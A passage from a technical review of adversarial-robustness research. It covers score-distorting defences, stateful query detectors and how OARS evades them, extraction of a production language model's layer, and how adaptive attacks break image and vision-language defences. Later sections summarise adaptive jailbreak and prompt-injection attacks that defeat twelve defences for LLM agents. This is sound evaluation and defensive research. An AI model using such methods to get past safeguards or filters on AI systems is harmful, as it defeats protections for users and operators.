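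| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandit (L2) | Square Attack (L-infinity) | BruSLeAttack, which changes few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.68% | 99.38% | 79.78% |
| Noise added to the image | 1 point | 11.63% | 80.52% | 82.9% |
| Noise added to the logits | 0.6 points | 12.53% | 64.09% | 68.6% |
| Logits multiplied by a random number | 0 | 4.15% | 47.31% | 51.77% |
| AAA | 0.1 points | 3.33% | 43.41% | 66.78% |
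| Gradient confusion | 0 | 0.94% | 30.71% | 38.59% |

Noise works best against Bandit, which has to measure small differences, and much worse against attacks that make large changes and only check whether the result improves. Multiplying the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10 worked better than adding noise. Javeri and colleagues suspect that the multiplication sometimes pushes one probability so close to 100% that the gradient vanishes. If so, it works partly for the same reason as defensive distillation, and it would fail in the same way against an attacker who ignores the scores.

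The attacks in the table were limited to 1,000 queries, less than a fifth of the number needed to estimate one gradient by the two-sided method. Label-only attacks also routinely need more than 1,000. The table therefore shows only how well the defences hold up against an attacker who can make few queries.

### Scores that mislead on purpose

The last two defences in the table alter the scores deliberately instead of blurring them. AAA reshapes the scores so that the loss often slopes the wrong way. The gradient confusion defence, which Javeri and colleagues published in 2026, uses the model's real gradient to work out the most misleading answer it can give. For each query, it looks for a new set of probabilities that makes

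$$\langle \nabla_x f(x), \nabla_x \tilde{f}(x) \rangle$$

as low as possible, where $f$ is the true gap between the top two probabilities and $\tilde f$ is the gap the attacker sees. A negative value means that following the false gradient takes the attacker away from the goal. The top label has to stay the same, and the changes to the probabilities should add up to no more than 0.5. The defence needs no retraining and makes the model about 15% slower.

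Javeri and colleagues proved that if the angle between the true and false gradients is $\theta$ degrees, a small random change has a probability of about $\theta/180$ of looking helpful to the attacker when it is harmful, or the reverse. On ten ImageNet photographs, many of the angles they measured were near 50°, which would mislead a random search about 28% of the time. On ten CIFAR-10 photographs, the average angle stayed between 25° and 28°, which would mislead the search about 15% of the time.

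Those angles are well short of the more than 90° needed to make the inner product negative, which is the defence's aim. At 50°, a small step along the false gradient still achieves 64% of what a step along the true one would, since the cosine of 50° is 0.64. These measurements suggest that the defence slows an attacker down without reversing their progress. Yet Square Attack's success rate fell from 99.38% to 30.71%, a larger drop than the angles would suggest, and the successful attacks took only 11 queries on average. The attack seems to either succeed almost immediately or get stuck, so switching to a different attack might help even if more queries wouldn't.

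Javeri and colleagues did run two adaptive attacks, both built on Square Attack, against a different kind of ImageNet network called ViT-B/16:

| Defence | Averaging ten answers | Pendulum | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Logits multiplied by a random number | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

They concluded that gradient confusion is the strongest of the three under adaptive attack, but neither attack was designed for it. Averaging removes randomness, and gradient confusion isn't random, so ten repeats of a query give ten identical answers. Javeri and colleagues say that averaging can't remove a fixed bias. Pendulum, which comes from the paper on random multiplication, reverses direction when progress stalls. It is better suited to AAA, whose false slopes go up and down, than to gradient confusion, which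 keeps pushing the attacker the same way.

The adaptive results also look odd beside the ordinary ones. On the same network, plain Square Attack succeeded against gradient confusion 33.83% of the time under the L-infinity budget and 12.38% under the L2 budget. Javeri and colleagues don't say which budget the adaptive tests used. If it was L-infinity, both adaptive attacks did worse than the attack they were meant to improve. If it was L2, Pendulum more than doubled the plain attack's success rate, and a purpose-built attack could well do even better.

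Javeri and colleagues did not test label-only attacks, the most obvious way to adapt to gradient confusion. The defence never changes the top label, so an attacker who knows about it can ignore the scores and run the Boundary Attack, or train a surrogate on the labels, exactly as if the defence weren't there. Javeri and colleagues left these attacks out because score-based ones are generally stronger. That is true against an undefended model, but a poor reason once the defence has corrupted the scores. Their results are good evidence that gradient confusion hampers existing score-based attacks with a small number of queries, but weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

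The defence also distorts the probabilities that honest customers receive. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the changes added up to 0.58 per photograph on average, the same total as moving 29 percentage points from one class to another. Anyone who uses the scores to decide when to trust the model would be relying on inaccurate numbers.

### Spotting runs of similar queries

Score-based and label-only attacks send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which a service can watch for. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed recording each customer's queries and looking for runs of similar pictures. They called this stateful detection because the system remembers earlier inputs instead of judging each one alone.

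Chen and colleagues' detector uses a neural network to convert each picture into a short list of numbers. Pictures that look alike get similar lists, even if one is rotated or shifted. The detector measures the average distance from each new query's list to the nearest lists from the customer's earlier queries. If the distance is too small, the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a customer sent them in random order. They also tried to evade the detector by altering each query before sending it, which they called query blinding, but it still worked.

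An attacker can open more accounts, so a later system called Blacklight keeps one record of all customers' queries and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. To search the record quickly, it compares hashes, which are short codes computed from segments of each image. Blacklight's developers reported that no existing attack succeeded against it. Assuming the service cleared the record daily, they calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack.

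In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) got round Blacklight by learning from its rejections, which show that a query was too close to an earlier one. Their method, OARS, first sends trial queries to find out how far apart queries have to be. It then runs an ordinary attack with that spacing and replaces any queries the service still rejects. The wider spacing makes gradient estimates rougher, but they remain good enough for the attack to work. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it has one.

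The table shows attack success rates against Blacklight on 100 images, with up to 100,000 queries per image. NES estimates gradients from the model's scores, while SurFree and the Boundary Attack use only its labels.

| Images | Attack | Ordinary version | With query blinding | With OARS | Average queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 0% | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |
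| ImageNet | NES | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| ImageNet | SurFree | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 0% | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Query blinding failed because it altered the pictures by random amounts, which either left them recognisable to the detector or spoiled the information the attacker wanted. Feng and colleagues estimated that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 at online services' prices. They beat the original detector, which closes accounts, more simply by running ordinary attacks from several accounts. All six attacks they tried needed fewer than 25 accounts, and Square Attack needed only two.

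A service could respond by also flagging queries that are less similar to each other, but it would then flag more innocent customers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries such a detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms. Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.1% is probably optimistic, because they assumed that customers send unrelated pictures, while a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical ones.

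Attackers and defenders both made progress in 2026. In January, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) described a label-only attack whose queries vary so much that Blacklight detected none of its runs on ImageNet. Blacklight detected 95% to 100% of the runs of competing attacks. In June, Lee and colleagues published a detector with two stages. The first looks for similar queries, using hidden random numbers so that the attacker can't work out how it compares them. They had found that Blacklight's fast comparison is open to attack because someone can make two similar pictures with different hashes. The second stage looks at how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores that Lee and colleagues don't expect from a security camera.

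With this second check in place, the first can flag more possible attacks. Lee and colleagues report that their detector caught up to 100% of attacks with false alarms of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for other leading detectors, and that it withstood OARS. This is an improvement, but a 6% false-alarm rate would still flag 60,000 of every million innocent query sequences. OARS is also three years older than the second check and doesn't try to hide the pattern in the scores, so withstanding it is only weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who does.

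Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss a transfer attack computed on a surrogate model trained elsewhere, because the attacker sends the target only the finished image. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and suggested combining the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which was designed for such attacks.

### What services withhold, and what gets out

A service that keeps its weights private must still decide what to include in its answers. MetaMind returned a label, while Amazon's service also returned probabilities, which Papernot and colleagues chose not to use. Some services add an explanation, such as a heat map of the regions that most influenced the answer. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that popular methods compute these maps from the model's gradients, so a company that hides its gradients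 may still reveal part of them through its explanations.

Oliynyk and colleagues study model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour or recovering its design or weights. They found 97 papers on copying behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. Some of the attacks need no real images, because the attacker generates artificial queries. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that only a small fraction of the results are comparable, since the papers assume attackers with different data, access and numbers of queries. An attacker who wants to sell a rival service needs an accurate copy, but one who wants adversarial examples only needs a copy that makes similar mistakes, as MetaMind's case showed. An attacker with access to the hardware may be able to recover the model's exact architecture or weights from power use, electromagnetic signals and timing.

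Language models can reveal more through their outputs, because they compute a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Services may return some of these scores as log-probabilities, the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, or withhold them all. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that such scores could reveal part of the model itself. A language model's last layer turns a short list of internal numbers into tens of thousands of token scores, so the scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers on the list. By collecting enough answers, the researchers could count those ways and reconstruct the layer, apart from an ambiguity that doesn't affect its output. This cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, whose internal lists had 1,024 and 2,048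 numbers. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The attack recovered only one of the model's many layers, far too little to run projected gradient descent on the whole model.

Restricting the scores makes that kind of extraction harder, but an attacker can still train a copy on the answers themselves. Some developers have tried distorting the scores to spoil the copy's training, much as gradient confusion distorts gradients to mislead an attack. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which proposes distorting gradients to protect hidden watermarks in generated images, notes that the earlier defences for classifiers are ineffective against extraction that uses only labels. A service can withhold or falsify its other outputs, but it has to give customers the answers they are paying for, and those are enough to train a surrogate.

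## How can real robustness be told from hidden gradients?

When an attack on a defended model fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed inputs that would fool it. Testers can often tell which by running several attacks and checking whether the results make sense together. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs alongside their study of the ICLR 2018 defences. Each is a result that working attacks should not produce.

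### Five warning signs

An iterative attack should beat a one-step attack because it can recompute the gradient at each step. If the one-step attack does better, the iterative one has probably got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss. This happened in the developers' own tests of random resizing, where a one-step attack was more effective than Carlini and Wagner's iterative one.

A white-box attack should beat a black-box attack, because an attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. But images computed with another network fooled the Inception v3 network trained on one-step attacks more often than images computed with its own gradient did.

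An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a truck. If the attacker can change each colour value by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, they can still turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle. A model without randomness then has to give every photograph the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can't be right more than 10% of the time.

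Random noise normally does far less damage than a deliberate change of the same size, so random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest testing this with 100,000 or more random points within the allowed perturbation size. If random search succeeds where the gradient attack fails, the gradient probably points in the wrong direction.

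Finally, a larger budget should produce more successful attacks, because it includes every change that the smaller one allows. If the success rate stays flat or falls, the attack is missing adversarial examples that it could have found with the smaller budget.

Mądry and colleagues had run all of these checks on their adversarially trained network, which is one reason Athalye and colleagues believed that its gradients were sound. But a network can also pass the checks because the attacks are weak. For instance, a tester who runs only a weak black-box attack will never see it beat the white-box one.

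### A defence that passes all five

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, complained that developers still concluded that their defence's robustness was real if none of the signs appeared.

Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds fresh random noise to the network's weights each time it runs:

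$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i + \alpha\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer, and the network learns the noise level $\alpha$ during adversarial training. The defence's developers had reported that it passed all five checks.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. They attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent and five restarts, then repeated the attack using EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 4/255:

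| Network | No attack | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| With noise | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise appeared to add almost ten percentage points of robustness against the ordinary attack, but against EOT the noisy network was more than six points worse than the plain one. The same reversal occurred in all 16 versions tested, which included two types of network, two budgets and several ways of adding the noise. The noise may have made the network less robust by weakening the attack used in adversarial training, as thermometer encoding did.

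The table also helps to explain how the defence could pass. A ten-step attack still works better than a one-step attack, so the first warning sign is absent. A single noisy gradient is inaccurate but still points roughly the right way, so an attack that follows it makes progress. A weakened attack can easily show none of the five signs, even though they can reveal one that has broken down.

The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues relied on the developers' claim that the defence passes and did not run all five checks on their own ImageNet networks. They recommended adding an EOT attack to the list but conceded that even this might not catch every case.

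Some developers still conclude that a defence is robust because black-box attacks succeed less often than gradient attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) describes a malware detector that rounds its input more coarsely when it is less certain. Two black-box attacks succeeded 24.3% and 18.7% of the time, while gradient attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi concluded that the robustness was genuine. But they had limited the black-box attacks to 5,000 and 3,000 queries, and they also suggested that the rounding helped by disrupting gradients. Their attack combining BPDA and EOT succeeded 31.5% of the time, less often than ordinary projected gradient descent, at 35.2%. The combined attack was designed for this defence, so it should have done at least as well unless it had a smaller budget.

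### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and two other researchers published *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a study of thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost no developers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The four researchers still got round all thirteen defences, using only well-known techniques. The developers of twelve accepted that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

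A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The table gives five of the thirteen defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Problem with the original tests | Claimed | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Few steps and weak black-box attacks | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
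| Error-correcting codes | Numerical errors spoiled the gradients | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged the results of failed attacks | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| The Odds Are Odd | The attack had the wrong goal | Caught 71.4% of attacks | Caught none |

The paper on the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the grey-rectangle argument limits accuracy to about 10%. This excess was a warning sign of gradient masking, but the paper cited the result as evidence against masking because accuracy fell as the budget grew. The defence's code took logarithms at two points where rounding errors ruined the gradient. The four researchers removed these unstable steps and attacked the logits instead.

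A sixth warning sign may be an adaptive attack that does hardly any better than one that ignores the defence. This happened on one network when the developers of mixup inference, which blends each picture with randomly chosen others before classifying it, tested their defence. Knowing about a defence usually helps an attacker a lot, so the four researchers suspected that the developers' adaptive attack was badly designed. It averaged several finished adversarial images, each from an attack that had already failed. The researchers instead averaged the gradients at every step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without the defence.

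### Gradients that are correct but useless

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to spoil the gradient. In each layer of the network, it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 3.1, 2.0, 1.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the defence keeps two. The next layer receives 3.1, 2.0, 0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the 1.9 to 2.1, the next layer receives 3.1, 0, 2.1, 0 and 0. Many such switches happen at once in a large network, so the loss jumps up and down as the picture changes. The gradient is accurate between two jumps, but it can't be used to predict the loss beyond the next one.

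The developers tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, which they called the strongest kind of black-box attack. But according to the 2020 study, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less, such as the developers' claim of 50.0%. The developers had not tried attacks that query the defended model directly.

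The researchers first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss swung wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. When they plotted the loss, they saw that it jumped even when the input changed by less than 0.1%. They therefore used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope around the current picture, rather than relying on the slope at a single point. After 100 steps of this attack, the defence's accuracy was 0.16% when combined with adversarial training and 0% without it. Adversarial training alone leaves about 47% accuracy at this perturbation budget, so adding the defence made it much less effective.

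This attack takes a lot of computation, since it requires about two million perturbed copies of each picture. But it refutes the claim, because the developers had set no limit on the attacker's computing time.

### An attack with the wrong goal

Hidden gradients don't explain what went wrong with The Odds Are Odd. This detector adds random noise to a picture and checks how the logits change. Let $g(x)$ be the predicted label's lead over some other label. The detector computes how much of that lead disappears, on average, when it adds noise $\delta$:

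$$s(x) = g(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\,[g(x+\delta)]$$

It rejects the picture if the loss of lead is too large for any other label. Here is an example with invented numbers, where the detector rejects any picture that loses more than 3:

| Picture | Lead | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| Smallest change that fools the classifier | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | Rejected |
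| Projected gradient descent | 30 | 12 | 18 | Rejected |
| The same, with EOT | 30 | 22 | 8 | Rejected |
| Copy of another photograph's logits | 8 | 6 | 2 | Accepted |

The detector can catch Carlini and Wagner's attack because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, so noise easily changes it back. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss, which gives the wrong label a suspiciously large lead over the other labels. The detector's original evaluation included an adaptive attack that combined projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation (EOT). This combination makes the wrong label more stable under noise, but its lead is still far too large to avoid detection. A perfect search for the highest loss would not have helped, because the detector easily spots the images with the highest loss.

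The four researchers changed the goal. They took an ordinary photograph $x_t$ from another class and looked for a small change that would give the attacked picture the same logits, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The resulting pictures fool the classifier, which labels them with the same confidence as a normal photograph. The detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. With EOT added to the new goal, it caught none.

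The original tests had shown no clear warning signs, partly because the developers published little besides detection rates. The five checks compare how well different attacks search, so they may reveal nothing if every attack is optimising the wrong objective.

### Can a tool do the testing?

The 2020 study concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so a tester has to examine each defence and adapt the attack to it.

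That same year, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which requires no adjustment. It combines four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail:

- Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget. At set points, they check whether at least three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss. If not, they halve the step and go back to the best picture so far.
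- The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
- The fourth is Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

One of the gradient attacks uses a new loss designed to withstand the scaling trick behind defensive distillation. If $y$ is the correct label and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits, the basic version is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

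For the cat picture with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, this gives −1.0/1.9, or −0.53. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −100/190, which is the same number, so large logits can't make this loss's gradient vanish.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. Many developers had therefore overestimated their models' robustness by running standard attacks badly.

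Ensemble diversity failed in this way. Its developers had tested it with a ten-step attack. Using the same type of attack, the researchers in the 2020 study lowered accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size, to 10% by running 250 steps, and to 7% by repeating the attack three times. To reach 0%, they needed a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original. A tool can try settings like these automatically, without anyone having to understand the defence.

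But a tool with a fixed list of goals can't add a new one, such as copying another photograph's logits. AutoAttack's automatic step size can also be less effective against hidden gradients. It usually beat ordinary projected gradient descent, but most of the models where it did worse had hidden gradients, and an extremely large fixed step worked best on them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also automated the choice of attacks, but it combined the same kinds of attack as AutoAttack.

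Croce and Hein presented their AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. In July 2026, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* still described it as a popular benchmark, thanks to its fixed settings, variety of attacks and automatic checks that the attacks have run long enough. The evidence so far suggests that a fixed tool can't replace an adaptive attack. It doesn't rule out automation by AI agents that write new attacks, which a later section discusses.

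### The best result on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks defences by the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, and also lists their accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 defence with the highest AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was not the one ranked first.

Under AutoAttack, the winner was MeanSparse, with 75.28%. This is the figure given near the start for the most robust model in *VanillaBench*. MeanSparse, published in 2024, is an addition to a network that has already had adversarial training. It removes small variations in the network's internal values around their averages, on the theory that an attack depends on these more than ordinary classification does. When testers ran AutoAttack's two gradient attacks with BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the addition. RobustBench shows the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a similar collection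 with 100 classes:

| Data | Network alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack's gradient attacks with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that had held up under every published test was therefore 73.71%. The network that achieved it was adversarially trained with 300 million artificial images and labels 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly. If a new defence reaches 80% at the same perturbation budget without adversarial training, a faulty test is more likely than a breakthrough.

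RobustBench's entry rules are meant to exclude defences that only make gradient attacks harder. They prohibit randomness and optimisation loops, which would rule out random resizing, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. RobustBench also calls for adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's checks indicate that it may have overestimated a model's robustness. MeanSparse scored only about two percentage points higher under AutoAttack than under the stronger test, but ranking by AutoAttack alone would have moved it from second place to first.

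### A better attack needs a control

Privacy researchers have run into the same problem. In a model inversion attack, someone with a model's weights uses gradient descent to try to reconstruct recognisable pictures from its training data, such as people's faces. A defence can therefore block the attack by disrupting the gradients, without removing the information from the model.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, made two simple changes to a standard attack. They replaced its loss and made its steps ten times larger. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognised the reconstructed face as the intended person:

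| Model | Standard attack | Best of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS, which suppresses gradients | 10.5% | 69.2% |

The new attacks were better in general, so a higher success rate against a defence doesn't prove that the defence had hidden anything. The undefended model shows how much of the increase to expect from better attacks alone. Success rose by a factor of only 1.18 against the undefended model but 6.59 against NegLS, so most of NegLS's apparent privacy came from a badly tuned attack. NegLS still leaked less than the undefended model, and may offer some real protection.

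### Diagnosing a case from 2026

A defence published in 2026 provides a chance to apply these checks. It protects vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the model ignores its user and does what the attacker wants, such as printing a link to a malicious website. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, found that these attacks depend on a few image tokens, the lists of numbers that represent parts of the picture inside the model. Their defence scores each token $e_j$ by how strongly it affects $h_1$, the model's internal state just before its first word:

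$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$$

It then replaces the top 5% of tokens with zeros. In the main tests, this made most attacks almost completely ineffective. But those attacks ignored the defence, so the results show only that it works against an oblivious attacker. A rival defence, DiffPure, purifies each picture with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. It stopped every attack in the main comparison, but none was designed to survive purification, so this result has the same limitation.

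Zhang and colleagues also tried three attacks designed to account for their defence. One penalised high scores on the tokens the defence would mask. Another masked those tokens at every step and computed the gradient through the rest. The third replaced the all-or-nothing mask with a smooth one, so that the attacker could compute a gradient through the masking. The smooth-mask attack made no real progress in 10,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues observed that the optimisation was unstable, and suggested that the gradient from the mask conflicted with the one needed for the attack.

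The table shows how often the attacks made the model answer a harmful request:

| Budget | No defence | Defence, attack unaware of it | Penalty on high scores | Masking at every step | Smooth mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 4.55% | 19.09% | No success |
| 64/256 | 68.18% | 0.00% | 26.36% | 31.82% | No success |

The failure of the smooth-mask attack shows that one obvious way of attacking the defence doesn't work as it stands, which may slow an attacker down, but it isn't evidence that the model is robust. The attack that masked tokens at every step succeeded up to 31.82% of the time, so pictures that beat the defence exist, and the smooth-mask attack most likely failed to find them. K-winners-take-all also made optimisation unstable, just before its accuracy under attack fell to 0.16%. Both defences keep or discard values according to their rank, and a small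 change to the picture can alter which ones they discard.

The column for the undefended model also contains a possible warning sign. Success falls from 82.73% to 68.18% when the budget doubles, although the larger budget includes every picture that the smaller one allows. The attack itself may not be the cause, because Zhang and colleagues computed each picture using one set of requests and tested it on another, and a picture can overfit to the first set. But a different attack, a version of the self-adjusting one in AutoAttack, reached 97% on the same model at the smaller budget. The adaptive attacks seem to build on the weaker method, since Zhang and colleagues compare them with its results.

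The defence reduces the success of every attack they tried, and they claim only that it keeps some of its effect against an informed attacker. How much of its effect it keeps is unclear, because all three adaptive attacks follow gradients through a model whose gradients may be unreliable. A tester could average the gradient over many random perturbations, as the 2020 study did, or use an attack that needs no gradients. With no limit on the budget, the smooth-mask attack should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the problem is with the attack.

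Zhang and colleagues could run a check that takes even less computation by measuring the smooth-mask attack's loss on the pictures they already have that beat the defence. If the loss is low, good solutions existed and the attack failed to reach them. If it is high, the smooth mask is a poor substitute for the real one, and the attack was minimising the wrong loss.

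## Do defences for language models repeat the pattern?

Language models face two kinds of attack that resemble adversarial examples. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model do something its developer has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into text that the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools to send emails, make payments or delete files.

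Defences for language models have partly repeated the pattern. Many looked strong because their developers tested them against a fixed list of old attacks, but failed once attackers adapted. Hidden gradients matter less than they did for image models, because most attacks on language models don't use gradients.

### Why attackers rarely use gradients

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but has to replace a token outright. A gradient attack on text therefore calculates how the numbers that represent each token should change, then searches for real tokens that come close. The gradient is a poor guide because swapping one token can change the model's reply unpredictably. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to write 20 tokens.

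*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers of language models usually have no perturbation budget, so they can write whatever they like. Many successful attacks rely on persuasion or a long conversation, which are hard to express as a loss. People were therefore still finding better attacks in 2025 than automated methods did, whereas for images projected gradient descent does far better than any person.

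Gradients can still work against small models whose weights the attacker has. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, used GCG and related methods on two agents built on open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing and extra training. To beat a detector, they looked for text that minimised

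$$\alpha L_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{detect}}$$

The first term is low when the agent is likely to follow the injected instruction, and the second is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. Carlini and Wagner used the same idea earlier when they combined a classifier and its detector into one function. A detector that caught 61% of ordinary injections caught 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other. All eight defences failed more than half the time.

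Some of that increase came from using a stronger attack. On the 8-billion-weight agent, ordinary injections had succeeded only 9% of the time without a defence. The main comparison doesn't include the gradient attack on an undefended agent, so it shows that the defences fail but not how much each one helps.

### Twelve defences

The largest study of this kind is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2026. The twelve defences belong to four families:

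- **Prompting** defences add markers or reminders to help the model stick to the user's request.
- **Training** defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- **Filters** use a separate model to screen text for attacks.
- **Secret-signal** defences run a hidden test that an injected instruction is likely to disturb.

Nasr and colleagues defined three levels of access, much like those for image classifiers: the weights, the scores or only the finished text. They attacked with a gradient method, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, a search program and people. Each proposed an attack, rated the result, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and used the gradient method against only one defence.

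The search program uses a language model to rewrite earlier attempts, with the target's replies as feedback. It could make up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks such as handling email and travel bookings. AgentDojo also comes with a fixed attack, which many developers had used to test their defences.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded. Rows with a percentage in the fixed-attack column are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

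| Defence | Family | Fixed attack or original test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | No comparable figure | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | No comparable figure | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Near zero | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
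| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret signal | Near zero | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret signal | 0% | 89% |

The fixed attack is a poor test because it succeeded only 30% of the time with no defence. It has since become even less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) ran a selection of the old test cases on a recent model, and none succeeded, with or without a defence. New cases succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 20% with MELON.

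PIGuard was the most effective defence, blocking the search program's attacks in 29% of the scenarios where they could succeed against the undefended model. But it also removes harmless text that the agent needs. Gemini completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without PIGuard and 39% with it.

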